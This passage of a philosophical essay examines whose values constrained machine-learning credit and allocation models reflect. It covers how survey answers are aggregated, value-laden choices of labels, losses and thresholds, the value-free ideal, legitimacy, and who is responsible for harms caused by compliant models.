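The most popular rule was counterfactual fairness. As the program defined it, the familiar approach of banning an input from the model is enough to satisfy the rule for every applicant. Technical writers usually mean something stronger by the term. *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations* (Bian and You, 2025) explains that the causal definition also counts changes that the trait produces in other inputs. If a woman would have had a different job as a man, the comparison has to change the job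 too. Participants who wanted to remove an input's influence may have wanted this stronger protection, which a ban would not give them.

Luo and colleagues excluded the answers of four of their 30 recruits, who thought a fair model should judge people by their ability to repay and cared about which inputs went into it. They also excluded part of the answers from three others who wanted certain inputs kept out of training. This is a defensible way to study how people judge outcomes, and they report it openly, but a lender that did the same would be deciding what fairness means before asking anyone.

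Ten of the 26 participants changed their rankings by the end. Most moved only one input, usually near the top, so the exercise mostly refined their views. Nine participants said that understanding the rules took considerable time and effort. The researchers were satisfied that everyone had understood, but a lender could hardly give two hours of individual help to thousands of applicants.

### Combining answers that conflict

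The result of a survey can depend on how the answers are combined. Suppose the imaginary lender asks 1,000 people whether its model may use age. Of the 900 people under 62, 80 percent say yes, and of the 100 aged 62 or over, 10 percent do. Overall, 73 percent approve. If the lender gives each age group equal weight, approval drops to 45 percent. If it requires a majority in every group, the model can't use age. This last method best protects older people, who have the most to lose. But applying it to every group and every input might leave the model with no inputs.

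Tolerances raise a similar problem. Suppose five people would accept gaps of 0, 0, 5, 10 and 40 percent. Luo and colleagues suggest that a modeler could take the most common value, 0, although three of the five would accept more. The one person at 40 pulls the average up to 11. The middle value, 5, is a better choice because, if everyone prefers a limit closer to their own, it would beat any other number in a head-to-head vote.

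No such middle exists when people rank several different things. Suppose there are three equally large groups of patients. One ranks urgency first, then waiting time, then survival. Another ranks waiting time first, then survival, then urgency. The last ranks survival first, then urgency, then waiting time. Two-thirds of the patients then prefer urgency to waiting time, two-thirds prefer waiting time to survival, and two-thirds prefer survival to urgency, so whoever sets the order of the votes can make any of the three win. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century, and a transplant committee that voted on one factor at a time could run into it.

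Negotiation is an alternative to voting, but Luo and colleagues note that it scales badly, can end in deadlock and does not remove biases that most participants share. Another option, which Okada analyzes for organ sharing, is to guarantee each group a minimum before counting anyone's preferences. In his model, regions that pool their waiting lists waste fewer organs because one region's surplus can meet another's shortage. But if the shared list treats all patients alike, it can take so many organs from regions with many donors that their own patients end up worse off. Officials in the model can prevent this by adjusting the priority scores so that no region loses by joining. That protects a region from the majority, but it also makes the present distribution the baseline, including any unfairness in it.

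None of these methods determines whom to ask. The lender could survey its applicants, the people it has refused, or the whole public, including people who never applied because they expected a refusal. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. A vote can't settle it, because somebody would first have to decide who may vote. The lender can at least publish each group's answers separately, so anyone who disputes the result can recalculate it with a different method.

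## Whose values a constrained model reflects

A lender that surveys its applicants and adopts the rules they favor might say that its model now reflects the community's values. This could mean that someone's values shaped the scores, which would have been different if that person had cared about something else. It could also mean that the model's owner endorses the values behind it, which requires knowing what the model does and being willing to defend it. Or it could mean that the scores fit the values of the people the owner must answer to, such as applicants, regulators and the public.

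A constrained model can reflect values that neither its operators nor the people it scores endorse. Suppose a lender's founder capped the weight on income because the founder believed that poor people deserve credit. The founder has retired, the present managers have never looked at the cap, and most applicants think income should count for more. The scores still reflect the founder's values, although nobody at the lender endorses them.

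In *What does it mean to say that science is value-laden?*, Ward finds a similar ambiguity in debates about scientists' choices. Values may justify a choice, motivate it or influence it indirectly, and a choice may also affect something that people value. In one of Ward's examples, concern for animals and the climate would justify Peter's becoming a vegetarian, but he does it to fit in with vegetarian friends. Similarly, if a lender protects older applicants only to please a regulator, concern for older people justifies its rule but doesn't motivate it. Ward thinks some disputes about whether a scientific choice is value-laden are only apparent, because each side has in mind a different relation between values and choices.

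### A simple argument and four cases

Someone might settle the matter with a short argument:

1. Whoever sets a rule that changes the scores puts their values into the model.
2. The decision-maker sets the constraints.
3. So the model reflects the decision-maker's values.

Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would follow only in the sense that the decision-maker's values shaped the scores. The decision-maker might not endorse every score, because rules have effects that their makers don't foresee. The premises also have problems.

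A constraint may leave every score unchanged. Suppose the repayment rates in the lender's records had been 0.90, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.40 for people who were up to date, one month behind, two months behind and three or more months behind. The rates fall at every step, so training with or without the rule against rewarding lateness gives the same four scores. The managers endorse this model, but their rule did not shape it, and an outsider who saw only the scores couldn't distinguish this lender from one that had no such rule. The lender's policy of always training under the rule reflects the managers' values, but the rule will affect the scores only if a later year's records show a higher repayment rate for people who were further behind.

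A bank's managers might comply with Regulation B's rule on points for old age even though they think it is unfair to younger customers. The second premise is false in this case, because legislators and regulators set the constraint. Ward gives a similar household example. Keira, who wants to save money, lists the ten cheapest dogs at the animal shelter, and her son Randall picks the cutest of the ten. Keira's frugality influences Randall's choice even though he gives no thought to the price.

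Obeying a law doesn't show that a bank shares its values, since people can obey laws they disagree with. But the model can still reflect the bank's values where the law leaves it a choice. In the earlier scorecard, the most accurate way to comply took five points from applicants aged 30 to 44. The bank could have raised the oldest group's points instead, so its interest in accuracy explains the loss, not the law.

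A modeler may also have to choose between two equally accurate models that both satisfy the constraints. Suppose each wrongly refuses 50 good payers and wrongly approves 50 defaulters. One model refuses 40 self-employed good payers and 10 salaried ones, while the other refuses 10 self-employed and 40 salaried. The lender earns the same from both, so the modeler picks the one that runs on familiar software. The managers set every constraint, but the modeler determined which 50 good payers would be refused, and a preference for familiar software is not a moral view about the self-employed. So the first premise fails too, because a person can change the scores without putting any moral values into them.

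The modeler could instead toss a coin. Ward, borrowing a name from Magnus (2018), calls this the "randomizer reply" to the claim that values must decide whatever the evidence leaves open. A coin removes the modeler's motives, but the result still matters to the self-employed, so the choice remains value-laden in the sense that it affects something people value. Tossing the coin also presupposes that the difference between the two groups isn't worth the managers' attention, and the modeler has no standing to decide that for them. If the managers hear about the difference and have no reason to prefer either model, a coin seems a good way to choose, because neither group could then complain that someone had favored the other.

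The last case is a default setting that nobody considered. Suppose the lender's software approves anyone with a score above 0.50 unless someone changes the setting, but the lender's costs imply a threshold of 0.66. The 50 borrowers in the table who were two or more months behind scored 0.52, so the software would approve people like them. Each such loan loses $80 on average, and the same money would have earned $60 elsewhere, so 50 of them leave the lender $7,000 worse off. This leniency toward late payers reflects nobody's values, because the programmer who wrote the default had no lender in mind.

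*Demarcating value demarcation in ML*, a paper on which values may legitimately influence machine learning (ML), takes a stricter view of cases like this. According to the paper, "not taking a stance is also taking a stance", even for people who don't know they are doing it. That seems overstated, because managers who have never heard of the setting can't endorse it. They can still be answerable for it, because they had the power to change it and a reason to check.

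### Values in the label, the data and the loss

The simple argument covers only constraints, which are a small part of what shapes a model. In *On Predicting Recidivism*, Biddle (2020) argues that tools for predicting whether offenders will commit new crimes are value-laden in much the way human decisions are, because their designers have to make trade-offs. Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, lists the six stages at which Biddle finds these trade-offs: framing the problem, selecting data, weighing accuracy against explainability, defining fairness, choosing the form of the output, and deciding how much to disclose once the tool is in use.

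Recidivism tools often learn from arrests because no one has a record of every crime. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) note in *When is automated decision making legitimate?* that police may be selective about whom they arrest for the offenses they see. So officers' priorities help shape the labels, and therefore the scores, whatever constraints a court later adds.

It can be hard to tell whether a model's label, the outcome it is trained to predict, reflects or misrepresents its owner's values. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied an algorithm that a healthcare system used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted patients' future costs to estimate their medical need. Black patients had lower costs than equally sick white patients, partly because they received less care, so the algorithm underestimated how much they would benefit. This is usually explained as a mistake about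 what costs measure, but Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan suggest that the healthcare system may simply have wanted to reduce its costs. In that case, the label matched the goal and the goal was the problem. The model would be the same either way. Outsiders might learn more from what the owner does after someone explains the effect, since an owner that cared about need would change the label.

The loss also has to rank different mistakes. Suppose 800 of 1,000 applicants would repay and 200 would default, and the lender has two models that are each right 90 percent of the time:

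| | Cautious model | Generous model |
|---|---|---|
| Good payers refused | 70 | 30 |
| Defaulters approved | 30 | 70 |
| What the lender earns | $288,400 | $275,600 |

A loss that counts every mistake equally rates these models the same. A loss based on the lender's money favors the cautious model by $12,800. Someone who cared mainly about good payers getting credit would choose the generous model, which lends to 40 more of them. All three rankings can be consistent with the same constraints.

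Even the choice of how to search for a compromise can't be made on accuracy alone. Champion (2025), in *On Values in Fairness Optimization with Machine Learning*, considers methods that balance accuracy against fairness between groups. A good method should return a Pareto optimal model, one that can't be improved in accuracy or fairness without getting worse in the other. Some methods use the decision-maker's priorities to guide the search toward a single compromise, while others map the whole range of best compromises without them. Champion cites tests by Liu and Vicente (2022) on predicting salaries, in which neither approach was better overall. The unguided search found better compromises in some regions when fairness concerned gender, and the guided search did so in some regions when it concerned race. Modelers therefore have to choose for other reasons. A guided search takes less computation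 when they need only one compromise, while an unguided search gives finer control and is easier to update as new data arrive.

The decision-maker can state a preference before the search or wait to see the options. Suppose the lender's managers wait and receive this menu:

| Gap in approval rates | Profit |
|---|---|
| 40 points | $100,000 |
| 20 points | $96,000 |
| 10 points | $92,000 |
| 0 points | $60,000 |

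Narrowing the gap in approval rates from 40 points to 10 costs $8,000, and closing the last 10 points costs another $32,000. The point where the cost jumps is the "knee" of the curve, and Champion cites an argument that it is the point most likely to interest a decision-maker who has stated no preference. Highlighting the knee is sensible, but it gives the modeler some influence, because managers will probably choose the highlighted row. An applicant who regards equal approval rates as a right would not accept $32,000 as a reason to stop at 10 points.

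### Could any algorithm be free of values?

Johnson argues in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* that even a superhuman engineer with no selfish motives could not build a value-free algorithm for real-world use. Any set of records fits many rules that disagree about new cases, so the engineer has to add assumptions. Defenders of the value-free ideal accept this, but they say the assumptions should come only from epistemic values, such as accuracy, simplicity and consistency, which are supposed to lead to the truth, and not from moral or political values. Johnson gives two arguments against this ideal, both from feminist philosophy of science.

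One argument, from inductive risk, goes back to Richard Rudner (1953). Nobody can be certain of a prediction, so someone has to decide how much certainty is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Johnson's example, a program that recognizes human shapes with 75 percent accuracy may be good enough to switch on office lights, but the same accuracy would be disastrous in a self-driving car.

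The other argument, from Helen Longino, is that nobody can cleanly separate epistemic values from other values. Engineers who prefer a simple model to a flexible one have to justify the choice, usually by referring to what the model is for and who will use it. Johnson adds that a value such as simplicity can reflect the politics of the society in which it is applied. US regulators approved the sleeping drug Ambien in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women, because the trials had not considered average differences in metabolism. Twenty years later, researchers found that women were getting nearly twice the dose they should. Johnson blames a preference for simplicity in a society that treated the male body as the standard case.

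The Ambien example is good evidence that simplicity can hide harm. It is weaker evidence that epistemic and political values can't be separated, because the dose was also inaccurate for women, and researchers who cared only about accuracy would have had reason to check it. Johnson could answer that researchers rarely check everything, and that their values affect what they think is worth checking.

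Richard Jeffrey (1956) gave defenders of the ideal a reply to the argument from inductive risk. He argued that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report a probability and let others decide how to act on it. On this view, the risk program COMPAS only estimates how likely a defendant is to offend again, and the judge decides what to do about it. Rudner had already objected that asserting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is correct. Johnson grants Jeffrey's reply for the sake of argument. But it would protect few programs now in use, because most of them also classify people, and there is evidence that risk scores sway judges.

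Jeffrey's reply works for much of the imaginary lender's case. The modeler supplies probabilities and the managers set the threshold, so the modeler does not have to weigh the costs of different mistakes. When every cell of the table has plenty of borrowers, minimizing squared loss gives the share in each cell who repaid, regardless of whom the modeler cares about. But if the model is too simple to fit every cell, the choice of loss affects which applicants get inaccurate scores. Someone must still decide that repayment within two years is the outcome to estimate.

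Dotan (2021) tries to reach Johnson's conclusion from mathematics. Suppose a lender wants to predict whether a new kind of borrower will repay. If every possible pattern of outcomes is equally likely, then "will repay" and "will default" are each right half the time, and no other method can do better. Results of this kind are called no-free-lunch theorems. Dotan infers that without further assumptions, we can't choose between hypotheses by their accuracy. Other epistemic virtues, such as simplicity, then need a justification that doesn't rely on accuracy, and moral or social values are natural candidates to provide it.

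Sterkenburg (December 2025) thinks both arguments are too hasty. An engineer can fill the gap with beliefs about the subject. The team that built an early neural network for reading handwritten zip codes designed it around known facts about images, such as that a detector useful in one part of an image is likely to be useful elsewhere. Engineers make such assumptions to improve accuracy. The strongest form of the no-free-lunch result also assumes that all patterns are equally likely, which amounts to assuming that learning is impossible.

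Some general methods can also be justified without relying on anyone's politics. The most basic training method picks, from a limited family of rules, the one that makes the fewest errors on the training cases. A theorem guarantees that, with enough cases drawn independently from the same population as future ones, this rule will very probably be almost as accurate as the best in the family, whatever the population looks like. If someone asks, as David Hume did, what justifies induction itself, moral values don't provide a justification either.

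Sterkenburg does not conclude that algorithms are value-free. In practice, engineers replace the error count with squared error because the count is too hard to minimize, and theorists assume independent cases partly for mathematical convenience. Sterkenburg leaves open whether convenience belongs with the social and ethical values Johnson has in mind. It probably shouldn't, because a preference for tractable mathematics is not a view about how to treat people, though it may have moral consequences.

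A direction constraint can express either a belief or a moral norm. The lender's rule against rewarding lateness expresses a belief about borrowers if the lender would drop it after a million new records confirmed that very late payers were safer, and a norm if the lender would keep it. The managers may not know which they would do until they see such records.

Brown, in *For Values in Science*, reports a near consensus, though one "far from complete", among philosophers who study science and values that the value-free ideal is untenable. Brown argues that most recent defenses of the ideal fail. *Demarcating value demarcation in ML* goes further and declares the ideal "dead and buried" in machine learning. But if every model carries values, that fact alone is no objection to any particular model. To object, an applicant refused by a model would need to know whose values it reflects and what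 right those people had to impose them.

### Who may set rules for people who had no say

*Demarcating value demarcation in ML* surveys proposals for separating legitimate from illegitimate influences. Some approve a list of values, such as fairness or transparency. Others, popular among engineers, approve any value that doesn't reduce performance. The paper rejects the engineers' standard because a model can perform well on its test data and still be unsuitable for its purpose or its users. Holman and Wilholt (2022) point out a problem with lists, too, since people in pluralistic societies won't all agree on which values to include or how to rank them. Consulting people can narrow such disagreements but seldom ends them, as the surveys of applicants and transplant policy showed. It therefore matters who has the authority to decide while people still disagree.

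Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan ask whether the use of a model is legitimate before they ask whether it is fair between groups. Equal error rates for every race won't satisfy someone who objects to the police using facial recognition to oppress people. Public bodies need people to regard their power as legitimate because they answer to the public. Private firms need this too, because making important decisions about people gives a firm power over them. If people think the firm has no right to that power, they will resist, often through the law. The owner of a system that makes consequential decisions should therefore be able to justify it. The owner should show that the label serves goals that everyone with a stake can accept, test the model's accuracy in use, and give people a way to change or contest the result.

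They also describe how officials can lose authority to programmers. When officials hand over a vague policy, the programmers have to fill in the details and end up making policy themselves. Automation can also have the opposite effect, because it forces people to state their aims. Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang (2022) found that US housing authorities gave veterans priority over households with especially heavy rent burdens, and rarely explained why. A housing authority that had to name one outcome for a model to predict could not have left its aims so unclear.

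The economist Maximilian Kasy makes a broader version of the argument in *The Means of Prediction* (2025), where he holds that the main conflict over AI is between the people who control its objectives and everyone else. On this view, the lender's constraints should be judged partly by who controls them, because even admirable ones are chosen by a few managers who can later remove them.

Requiring everyone to accept the goals is probably too strict. A refused applicant and a shareholder may never agree about how much risk a lender should take. But people often accept decisions they dislike from a body they can vote out, appeal to or avoid, and this seems a more realistic standard.

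### The case for leaving it to the owner

Others would leave the choice to the model's owner and its experts, within the law. They argue that the lender is risking its own money and should lose applicants to competitors if its rules are foolish, and that the public has already had a say through legislation. Predicting the side effects of constraints also takes expertise, and people in the Glasgow study needed almost two hours with a researcher to choose rules for one credit model.

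American law partly follows this view. As Creel and Hellman (2021) explain, due process requires the government to have good reasons for its rules, because people can't take their case to a rival government. Private companies are often free to decide badly or even arbitrarily. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan reply that people don't tolerate lenders who choose applicants by coin toss. When a decision matters enough, the decision-maker owes reasons to the people it affects, and being able to try another lender does little to change that.

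Competition does not reliably weed out bad rules. A pointless rule that costs almost nothing will survive, and competition can even eliminate the fairer of two rules. Suppose one car insurer bans group membership as an input and charges $440 for street parking and $60 for a garage. Its rival averages its predictions over group membership and charges $350 and $150. Drivers who park on the street will move to the rival, drivers with garages will move to the first insurer, and the rival will lose $90 on each of its customers. The rival can afford its rule only if the law imposes it on every insurer. Customers also can't avoid a rule by switching lenders if all the lenders in town buy their scores from the same company.

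The appeal to legislation is stronger because legislators answer to voters. But an agency can change the rules even when most of the comments it receives oppose the change, as the CFPB did when it removed the effects test from Regulation B. An owner's compliance with the law therefore doesn't necessarily show that the public agrees.

Owners who go beyond the law can also impose their values on others. If the lender voluntarily equalizes approval rates among good payers in its two groups, it loses $90,000 on the extra loans and may recover the money from other borrowers, who had no say either. Anyone who objects to managers imposing their values should object to this too, however good the cause. Discretion is easiest to defend when the owner bears the cost, publishes the rule and deals with people who can realistically go elsewhere. By that standard, a small lender in a crowded market has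 a good deal of latitude, while a welfare department has very little. A transplant network also has very little, because a patient who needs a kidney can't choose another national waiting list.

Johnson suggests another way to use experts, which is to set up ethics boards like those that review research on human subjects. Their members would know moral philosophy, critical race theory and gender studies. Such a board could catch harms that engineers miss, but it would not settle who has authority, because applicants would not have chosen the board, just as they did not choose the managers.

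### When a compliant model does wrong

A model may satisfy every constraint and still treat someone badly. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe an automated system that assessed whether sick people qualified for a state-paid caregiver. One field asked about foot problems, and an assessor recorded none for one person because that person was an amputee. The answer was correct and the software applied its rules, yet the system treated a serious disability as a sign of health.

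A model like the lender's can't take the blame, because it is only what Moor calls an implicit ethical agent and holds no principles of its own. The people around it can each blame someone else. Helen Nissenbaum (1996) observed that software tends to scatter accountability in this way, because its decisions seem to come from nobody. Identifying whose values the model reflects won't always settle who is responsible. The managers were responsible for the default threshold even though it reflected no one's values. The bank opposed the rule on old age, which reflected the legislators' values, but it still decided which younger applicants would lose points.

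It is better to blame whoever could have foreseen the harm and had the power to prevent it. Suppose a loan applicant fell three months behind on payments because an employer's payroll system failed. The lender's managers had good reason to adopt the rule against rewarding lateness, and the modeler built it correctly. But the managers are at fault if they gave no one the authority to set the score aside. If a loan officer had that authority, heard the explanation and ignored it, most of the blame falls on the officer.

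Responsibility for the insurer's $440 price for street parking is harder to assign. Suppose the law bans the input, and the ban makes some drivers overpay. If the law also stops insurers from recording who belongs to the group, the insurer cannot average the input out, and legislators bear most of the responsibility. If the insurer may hold the data and knows about the proxy effect, it can no longer say that legislators made the choice. It would still be at a competitive disadvantage if it acted alone, so it could reasonably be expected to tell the regulator about the effect, but not to bankrupt itself.

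A lender that published its constraints, tested them and passed an audit has shown care, so it deserves less blame for a harm nobody could have predicted. It has a much weaker excuse for a harm it noticed and left outside the rules. So does a modeler who sees that two compliant models refuse different people and keeps quiet. The managers are responsible for the rules, but that doesn't make the modeler less responsible for keeping quiet, because several people can each be fully to blame for the same wrong.

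The lender can make it harder to shift blame by recording who chose each constraint, label, threshold and default, why they chose it, which alternatives they rejected, and who has the power to change it. For some choices, the lender won't be able to name anyone. The managers are responsible for those choices because they decided to use the model without finding out who had made them.
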